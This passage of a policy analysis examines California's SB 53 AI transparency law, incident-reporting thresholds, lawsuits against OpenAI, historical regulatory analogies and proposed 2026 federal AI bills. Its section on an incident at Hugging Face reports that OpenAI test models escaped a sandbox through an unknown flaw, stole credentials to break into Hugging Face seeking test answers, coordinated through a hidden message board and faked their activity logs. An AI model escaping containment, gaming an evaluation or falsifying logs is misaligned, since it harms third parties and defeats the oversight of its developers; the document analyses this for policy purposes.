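Some of these low marks are a little unfair. SB 53 has no rules on training data, but another California law, AB 2013, does. The low marks for safety and accountability are more justified, because SB 53 neither forbids a dangerous launch nor requires an audit.

Defenders of the law accept much of this description but draw a different conclusion. AEI calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets legislators base later rules on demonstrated risks. That defence works only if the law reveals evidence of those risks.

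*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, makes the same case for the law. But in the law's eleventh month, the report still treats some basic choices as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

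Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined companies that the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the earlier California report, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will need staff who can understand what developers send it.

Outsiders can't yet tell how many incident reports the office has received, because the reports are confidential and the first anonymised summaries are not due until 2027. Even the copies for the legislature and the governor may have parts blacked out, according to CalMatters (2025).

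Legislators don't seem to know much more. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that twice reviewed the bill, told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", the local news site Mission Local reported. She added that no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If the first summaries contain few incidents, that could mean there were few problems, or that the law's definition excludes most of what went wrong.

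### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The most prominent public allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. Its framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without those safeguards.

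OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the safeguards were necessary only if a model with high cyber capabilities could also work independently for long periods.

Within days of the launch, the Midas Project had compared a published promise with a published account of the company's conduct. Supporters of disclosure hope expert readers will do this so that ordinary customers don't have to. But only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the watchdog could do no more than publicise its complaint.

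OpenAI also benefited from its own unclear drafting. In contract disputes, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, so developers have another reason to write them vaguely. No penalty under the law had become public by early December 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much larger test of the law came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. To see their full ability, it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages.

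KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models then found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might have the answers to their test, and they broke into it with stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

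The public learned about the attack in stages:

| Date (2026) | What became known | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | an autonomous AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models had done it | OpenAI announced it |
| late August | about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack | OpenAI let outside researchers investigate |
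| November | OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI told the attorney general, who put it in a lawsuit |

None of these disclosures came from a report under SB 53. The outside researchers, from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, described in detail what the agents did but could say much less about the company. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

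An auditor with legal powers could have asked those questions. Employees might also have answered some of them, but late amendments narrowed who was eligible for whistleblower protection (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to OpenAI's own test. SB 53's reporting period starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't watch its models closely may have nothing to report. A law could require developers to monitor their models during testing, but that would be a binding limit.

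### Why did no law clearly require a report?

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. There are four kinds:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is hurt.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage.
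- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was limited, which leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each part of it uncertain.

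KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading, the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill and did not expect the models to attack a real company.

In July it was also unclear whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The August investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that the models were deceptive. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, had already told the 10 August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

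The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often can't judge whether an incident shows such a risk until they have the details that a report is meant to provide. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than the date and a short summary. OpenAI would not have had to explain how secure the sandbox was or whether it had missed earlier warnings.

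A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable for an ordinary data breach, but less convincing when a frontier model escapes its developer's control and attacks another company, which is close to what the law's supporters feared.

Senator Wiener thinks SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. That bill didn't require an injury, but it did require that an incident demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could also have disputed whether the attack did so.

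Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and these didn't trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One admission may have encouraged the others. But the argument that silence looks bad, which economists developed for company accounts, holds only if outsiders know there is something to disclose. If a developer's models escape without damaging anyone else's computers, the developer can stay silent without anyone noticing.

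Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI's case is an imperfect example, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and investigators might well have traced it.

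Later that month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The request may have been sincere, but OpenAI also had a competitive reason to make it, since a broader duty would make its rivals reveal their incidents too.

Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose security failures, whether or not anyone is hurt. Most reports could arrive in periodic batches with names removed, so that a company would lose less by reporting honestly. An agency would have the power to adjust the definition of a reportable event and to investigate.

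### Which laws did California use?

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on 16 November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

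The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. The state can base a claim under it on the breach of another law, so a violation of SB 53 could still become part of the case. Bonta's central allegations, which don't depend on an SB 53 violation, are that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public by claiming it kept them under strict control, and broke its own internal policies.

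The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, which provides only for fines. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices as well as pay penalties, and nuisance law allows a court to make a defendant remove a danger to the public. So to restrain a developer, California relied on general laws about conduct that long predate frontier AI.

OpenAI's public statements are still central to the case, because Bonta has to show that they differed from what the company did. If he wins, other developers might secure their tests better, but they might also publish fewer assurances about those tests unless a law requires specific ones.

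The complaint also casts doubt on the government's ability to verify what companies disclose. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims. But if they are true, an emergency agency that receives short summaries is unlikely to learn more than a state prosecutor with a subpoena did.

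Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies at length on the dangers of AI, including a warning in Anthropic's filing for its share sale that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic wrote the warning for investors, as securities law requires, and the groups are now using it to seek an injunction.

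### Are companies becoming more open?

A team led from Stanford University produces the best-known independent measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their training data sources, the computing power they used, or how they test for risks.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
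| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

Scores rose in 2024 partly because the method changed. The researchers searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked companies to submit reports, which led many to disclose information they had never published. The 2025 fall is also hard to interpret, because the team introduced new indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Still, the researchers concluded that transparency had deteriorated. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

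The December 2025 scores came out just before SB 53 took effect, so they can serve only as a baseline. Even later editions will measure the law's effect poorly, because much of the index is about data, computing power and the use of models, and SB 53 covers little of that. A developer could obey the law and still get a low score. A better test would compare only the scores on severe-risk indicators for companies the law covers.

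### Three gaps in training data rules

Developers were especially secretive about training data in the 2025 index, although legislators have tried to make them disclose more about it. California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to post summaries of the data they used. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in such rules and describe each as a gap.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained its model on her book. AB 2013 requires the developer to state whether its data include copyrighted works, and for most large models they obviously do. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to submit a text and find out whether it is in the data.

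The enforcement gap is the difficulty of checking whether what developers disclose is accurate. Complaints may have to come from people who know the facts, such as the workers who labelled the data or the firms that sold it. The impact gap is that a developer can obey the rule without changing its behaviour. For example, it can describe its data accurately and keep collecting it the same way.

Shen and colleagues wrote about data, but their analysis also fits incident reporting under SB 53 well. Legislators wanted early evidence of dangerous behaviour, but mostly defined incidents by the injuries that result. They could close this specification gap by changing the definition. An auditor couldn't close it, because OpenAI could have passed an audit of its incident reports without reporting the attack on Hugging Face. Closing the enforcement gap would take more money and expertise, and perhaps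 new technical methods that let a company prove a claim without revealing its secrets.

### Has anything changed inside the companies?

OpenAI changed its practices after the attack. In August it announced more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control over its models' weights, and more computing power for monitoring the models' written reasoning, according to San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). Transparency laws are meant to encourage changes like these. But publicity probably did much more than the statute to bring them about, since OpenAI had just suffered a humiliating public failure and state officials had said that SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

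But the Future of Life Institute's most recent AI Safety Index, as KQED reported in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. Competition may explain this. SB 53 may also have contributed, since a promise the state can enforce is riskier to make than a voluntary one. The law lets companies retreat in this way as long as they publish the new framework and their reasons, so the retreat was at least visible.

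The law may be having less visible effects. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected developers to become more reluctant to skip a safety test if they had to admit it publicly. If that has happened, outsiders would see only a routine test result and not that the company had considered skipping the test. Evidence could come from internal emails or from interviews with managers, like those in which managers described how California's toxic warning law had led them to reformulate products.

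Statistics will help less here than they did with securities. Researchers studying the 1964 reporting law could compare hundreds of companies it affected with others that already had to report. SB 53's main duties apply to only a handful of developers, which differ greatly from smaller ones, and New York and Illinois have passed laws for much the same group. The attack on Hugging Face also gave every developer, covered or not, a reason to secure its tests. Even with several more years of data, researchers may be unable to separate the effect of SB 53 from the effect of the attack.

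## When do binding limits win support, and does disclosure help or hinder them?

Daniel Kokotajlo supported AI transparency in 2024 partly because he hoped it would lead to stronger rules later. American drug law developed in that order. It began with labeling rules in 1906, and since 1962 companies have needed government approval before selling a new medicine.

### From drug labels to drug approval

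The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required manufacturers to state on the label whether a medicine contained any of eleven substances, including alcohol, morphine and cocaine, and how much. It also prohibited false labels, but a company could still sell almost any mixture. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the seller of a worthless cancer remedy had not broken the law, because the Act covered false statements about what a drug was but not about what it could cure.

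Franklin Roosevelt's administration proposed a stricter law in 1933, and Congress argued over it for five years. In the autumn of 1937, the Massengill company of Tennessee dissolved a new antibacterial drug, sulfanilamide, in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company had checked the flavour but not the toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because they were labelled "elixir", which falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

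The 1938 Act made companies send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. If the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead, much as a securities registration took effect after 20 days.

The next change began with a bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959. The bill would have weakened drug patents and made companies prove that their products worked, but by mid-1962 it had been greatly weakened in committee. That July, Americans learned that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the U.S. market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Within three months, Congress passed a law without Kefauver's patent proposals. It required companies to prove that their drugs worked and replaced the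 60-day rule with a duty to wait for the FDA's approval.

| Law | Main rule | House vote | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | labels must disclose dangerous ingredients | 241–17 | 63–4 |
| 1938 | the company must show safety before sale | no roll call | no roll call |
| 1962 | the company must prove efficacy and wait for approval | 347–0 | 78–0 |

The strictest of the three laws had no recorded opposition, so milder measures don't always attract more support. Both binding limits followed disasters that people could understand quickly. The harm appeared within days or months of someone taking a named product, which made the cause hard to dispute.

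The disasters don't explain what Congress put in the laws, though. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the safety review required since 1938 had already kept it from general sale in the United States. Requiring proof of efficacy would have added little protection against it. Kefauver already had that reform ready, and Congress passed it because of the crisis over thalidomide's safety.

Approval also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market without making them noticeably better. But when the FDA reviewed drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

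The labelling law helped the later limits modestly. It gave federal officials decades of experience with the industry, and in 1933 they exhibited harmful products that complied with the law, in a display reporters called the "Chamber of Horrors". But safety review came 32 years after the labelling law, and only after more than 100 deaths, so the first law can't have made the second inevitable.

### Ozone and the value of a substitute

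Companies accept a limit more easily when they can sell a substitute. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, damage the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. American regulators ordered warning labels on many CFC sprays in 1977 and banned most of those sprays the following year. Manufacturers already had cheap alternatives, such as pumps and other propellant gases.

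Refrigeration was harder because no replacement was ready. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for one in the 1970s but cut back the work when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be available in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported an international limit. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed industrial countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out.

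So a limit can pass before a substitute exists, as long as companies believe they can make one. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements at a higher price, which is close to the industry support for regulation that Stigler described. A frontier AI developer is in a weaker position. If the government blocks its newest model, the developer can keep selling the previous one, but may earn much less from it if competitors abroad are free to release theirs.

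### The asbestos ban and the burden of proof

Asbestos had killed far more Americans than sulfanilamide, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 was meant to cover such dangers. In July 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule under the act to end almost all use of asbestos in new products over about seven years. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule.

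The 1976 law let the EPA act against an "unreasonable risk", but only with the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. The measures available ranged from warning labels to a complete ban. Suppose the agency could choose between a label, a filter and a ban. The court read the law as requiring it to work out the costs and benefits of the label and show that an unreasonable risk would remain, then do the same for the filter, before it could turn to the ban. The EPA had considered and rejected labels and stricter workplace rules, but it had calculated the effects only of its ban and of doing nothing.

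The court also wanted the benefits of banning each product to justify the cost. The EPA estimated that the whole rule would cost $450–800 million and save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it discounted future benefits. That is at most about $5.4 million per life. But banning asbestos pipe alone would cost $128–227 million and save three lives, or $43–76 million per life. The judges remarked that toothpicks would kill more people than some of these products. They complained that the agency had not checked whether the substitutes were dangerous, including whether cars with other brake linings would stop as well.

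The drug laws require a company to prove its case before it can sell a product, while the 1976 law let a product stay on sale unless the EPA could prove the case against it. Both set legally binding limits, but the difference in the burden of proof made the drug laws much easier to use. The option of requiring disclosure also made the asbestos ban harder, because the EPA had to show that labels were not enough. After the 1991 decision, the EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that section before Congress rewrote it.

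Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, by 403 votes to 12 in the House and without a roll call in the Senate. The amendments dropped the "least burdensome" test and told the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, though cost still matters when the agency chooses a remedy. The chemical industry's main association supported the change. In return, companies got restrictions on new state rules, which had multiplied while the federal law was weak.

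In March 2024 the EPA used the new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. Chlorine manufacturers, the main users, got five years or more to convert their plants. Industry groups challenged the rule in the appeals court that had decided the 1991 case. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan in July. The ban stayed in force, and the lawsuits remained undecided.

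### Does a mild measure weaken support for a strong one?

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested crowding out directly. In six experiments, one of them with people who worked in policymaking, they asked participants whether they would introduce a carbon tax. Some participants could also choose a "nudge" under which electricity companies would put households on a renewable energy plan by default but let them switch back. Participants could choose both, but in the first experiment support for the tax was roughly 15 percentage points lower when the nudge was available.

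Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. When they told people how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, the effect disappeared, and the nudge stayed as popular as before.

Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) described companies' voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials, and varied how much the companies promised and how many took part. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

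Neither experiment tested a disclosure law. A default plan and a voluntary programme are both meant to reduce pollution by themselves, while a disclosure law provides information, which people may find less reassuring. The participants were also answering a survey, whereas lobbyists, committees and schedules influence what a legislature does. Still, the officials' answers suggest that knowledge of policy does not prevent the effect.

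How much crowding out should worry someone who wants a limit depends on what the disclosure is likely to achieve. The worrier in the earlier example put the chance of danger at 40%, valued a limit at 300, and valued disclosure at 140 if the government would act on half of all warnings. Suppose the limit has a 60% chance of passing if nobody proposes disclosure. Holding out for it is then worth 0.6 × 300 = 180. If a disclosure law cuts that chance by 15 points, accepting disclosure is worth

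0.45 × 300 + 0.55 × 140 = 212,

so the worrier should accept it despite the crowding out. But if the government would act on only one warning in ten, disclosure alone is worth about 27, the total falls to about 150, and the worrier should oppose it. The two choices are equal when the government acts on about 29% of warnings.

Disclosure has helped binding limits in some cases and hindered them in others. It helped with trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. In 2006 the FDA began to require food labels to state the amount of trans fat. Manufacturers switched to other oils, and the agency estimates that average consumption fell by 78% between 2003 and 2012. When the FDA ordered companies in 2015 to stop using the main source of trans fat, complying was cheaper because most of them had already found a substitute.

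The toxic release figures may also have helped win support for binding limits. The first national totals, in 1989, showed that more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals went into the air each year. The 1990 law that ordered new limits on toxic air pollutants passed by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. But that law also covered smog and acid rain, and President George H. W. Bush wanted it, so the figures were at most one influence among several.

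Cigarettes are the clearest case of a disclosure law hindering stronger rules. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require strong health warnings on packets and in advertisements. The next year Congress replaced this with a milder label on packets only and, until 1969, barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. Tobacco companies later cited the label as a defence when smokers sued them. The disclosure law itself took away the power to do more, so it could block stronger rules without any change in public opinion. Preemption in a federal AI law could have the same effect.

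### Europe's bans and its delayed safeguards

The European Union put bans and required safeguards into a single law, the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The bans took effect first, in February 2025. They prohibit using AI to score citizens on their social behaviour, to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm, to read employees' or pupils' emotions (except for medical or safety reasons), or to build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

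Few companies earned much from these practices, and the most disputed ban affected governments. Many members of the parliament wanted to ban police use of live facial recognition in public places. National governments resisted, and the final text lets the police use it for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

The safeguards for high-risk systems have been harder to put into effect. They require companies that sell AI for uses such as hiring, lending and education to manage risks, check their data, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and businesses complained about the cost. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. The same package banned AI systems that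 make sexual images of real people without their consent.

European legislators found it easier to ban disreputable uses of technology outright than to make ordinary companies pay for safer products. This fits the theory that support for a rule depends more on whether its costs fall on organised groups than on the form the rule takes.

### Anthropic asks for more than disclosure

Anthropic, the company that had done most to promote AI disclosure in the United States, changed its position in 2026. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why it had supported the state transparency laws. He wrote that they belonged to a group of policies that "preserve optionality", and that they "have felt like all that was possible". In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the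 real dangers.

He therefore gave two reasons for choosing disclosure: it would produce evidence, and nothing stronger could pass. Anthropic had made the argument about evidence in July 2025, before SB 53 passed, so it was not a flattering reason invented afterwards.

Amodei now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company framework published under the same title, calls transparency alone "no longer sufficient". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance, a motive that Stigler's theory would also suggest.

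In September he went further. AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, argued Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
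- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

This was a call to slow down rather than stop. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute had asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and none did. Amodei thinks that pause would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed within a jurisdiction.

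Amodei's change of mind seems to fit the option value argument, since he waited for evidence and then asked for a limit. But the evidence he cites came mainly from Anthropic's own work on its Mythos model and from an attack that no transparency law had forced OpenAI to report. He and Congress might have received the same warnings without any disclosure law.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and he questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

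### What Congress has considered

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to certain frontier models before release. An earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days. The final order cut this to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The administration kept the details confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September, advocates asked the president to release them, extending the demand for transparency to the government.

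Two days after the order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page draft would require frontier developers to report on their models and undergo outside audits, and would also protect whistleblowers and override some state AI laws (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*).

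This draft suggests that disclosure does not reliably win agreement. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A rival group of House members said in House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

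Preemption explains part of this. California's SB 53 added duties where there had been none. A federal bill that overrides state law also displaces existing state rules or blocks future ones, so a person who supports disclosure may still oppose the bill if those rules are stronger.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, combined disclosure with a power to stop a model. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

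1. Large developers publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, follow it, and pay for an annual audit.
2. The largest ones also hire a government-licensed verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time. It judges whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.
3. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
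4. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one. The Secretary can renew a full order only with a fresh finding.

Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The third and fourth steps address the weakness of SB 53 that Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized, since an official who receives a warning would have the authority to act on it. The duty to report incidents is also wider. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm. One of those three is loss of control, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable.

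However, the bill's burden of proof is closer to the asbestos law's than to the drug laws'. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, and the model stays available unless the Secretary can show that a catastrophe is imminent. The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on such grounds, and stops states from imposing new frontier transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties. If the emergency power proved too hard to use, federal and state officials would have few alternatives.

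In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters in mid-September, when the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Thune is the Republican majority leader, so his part in discussing such a power shows how far the debate had moved since the veto of SB 1047.

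Other members want different limits. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The bill revives the SB 1047 provision that no later state bill had copied.

The strictest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers would then have to make their case and get the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public, as drug companies must before selling a new drug.

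| Proposal (2026) | Main supporters | Strongest measure | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four other House members | compulsory outside audits | overrides some |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | temporary suspension of a model if catastrophe is imminent | overrides those on frontier transparency, audits and incidents |
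| Senate draft, September | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | power to block certain releases | overrides AI laws |
| Kill switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | shutdown orders | not reported |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | ban on superintelligence; pause; approval before release | not reported |

Congress had enacted none of these by early December.

Supporters of federal law also disagree about whether it should replace state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute on a framework by Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, insists that it must. Cantwell opposes replacing them if the federal standard is too weak. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In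 2016, the chemical companies accepted a stronger federal regulator in exchange for limits on the states, and a similar bargain may be the most likely route to a federal AI limit.

### The White House Accord

The administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

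The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is roughly what happened at Hugging Face. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

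The industry fought compulsory audits in California and New York, but six of its largest companies later accepted voluntary ones under the Accord. They can decide what the auditor examines, and no prosecutor can fine them if they stop. Their acceptance supports the view that companies objected less to the expense of an audit than to a judgement they could not control.

Malhotra and his colleagues found the most crowding out when most of the leading companies had joined a modest voluntary programme, and the Accord comes close to those conditions too. House Speaker Mike Johnson had already argued in September that AI companies "can self-police". But Amodei still asked for a law two months after the signing, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested that Congress could write some of the industry's own rules into law. If that happened, the voluntary stage would have been a step towards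 a binding limit.

### Do experts and companies still divide over limits?

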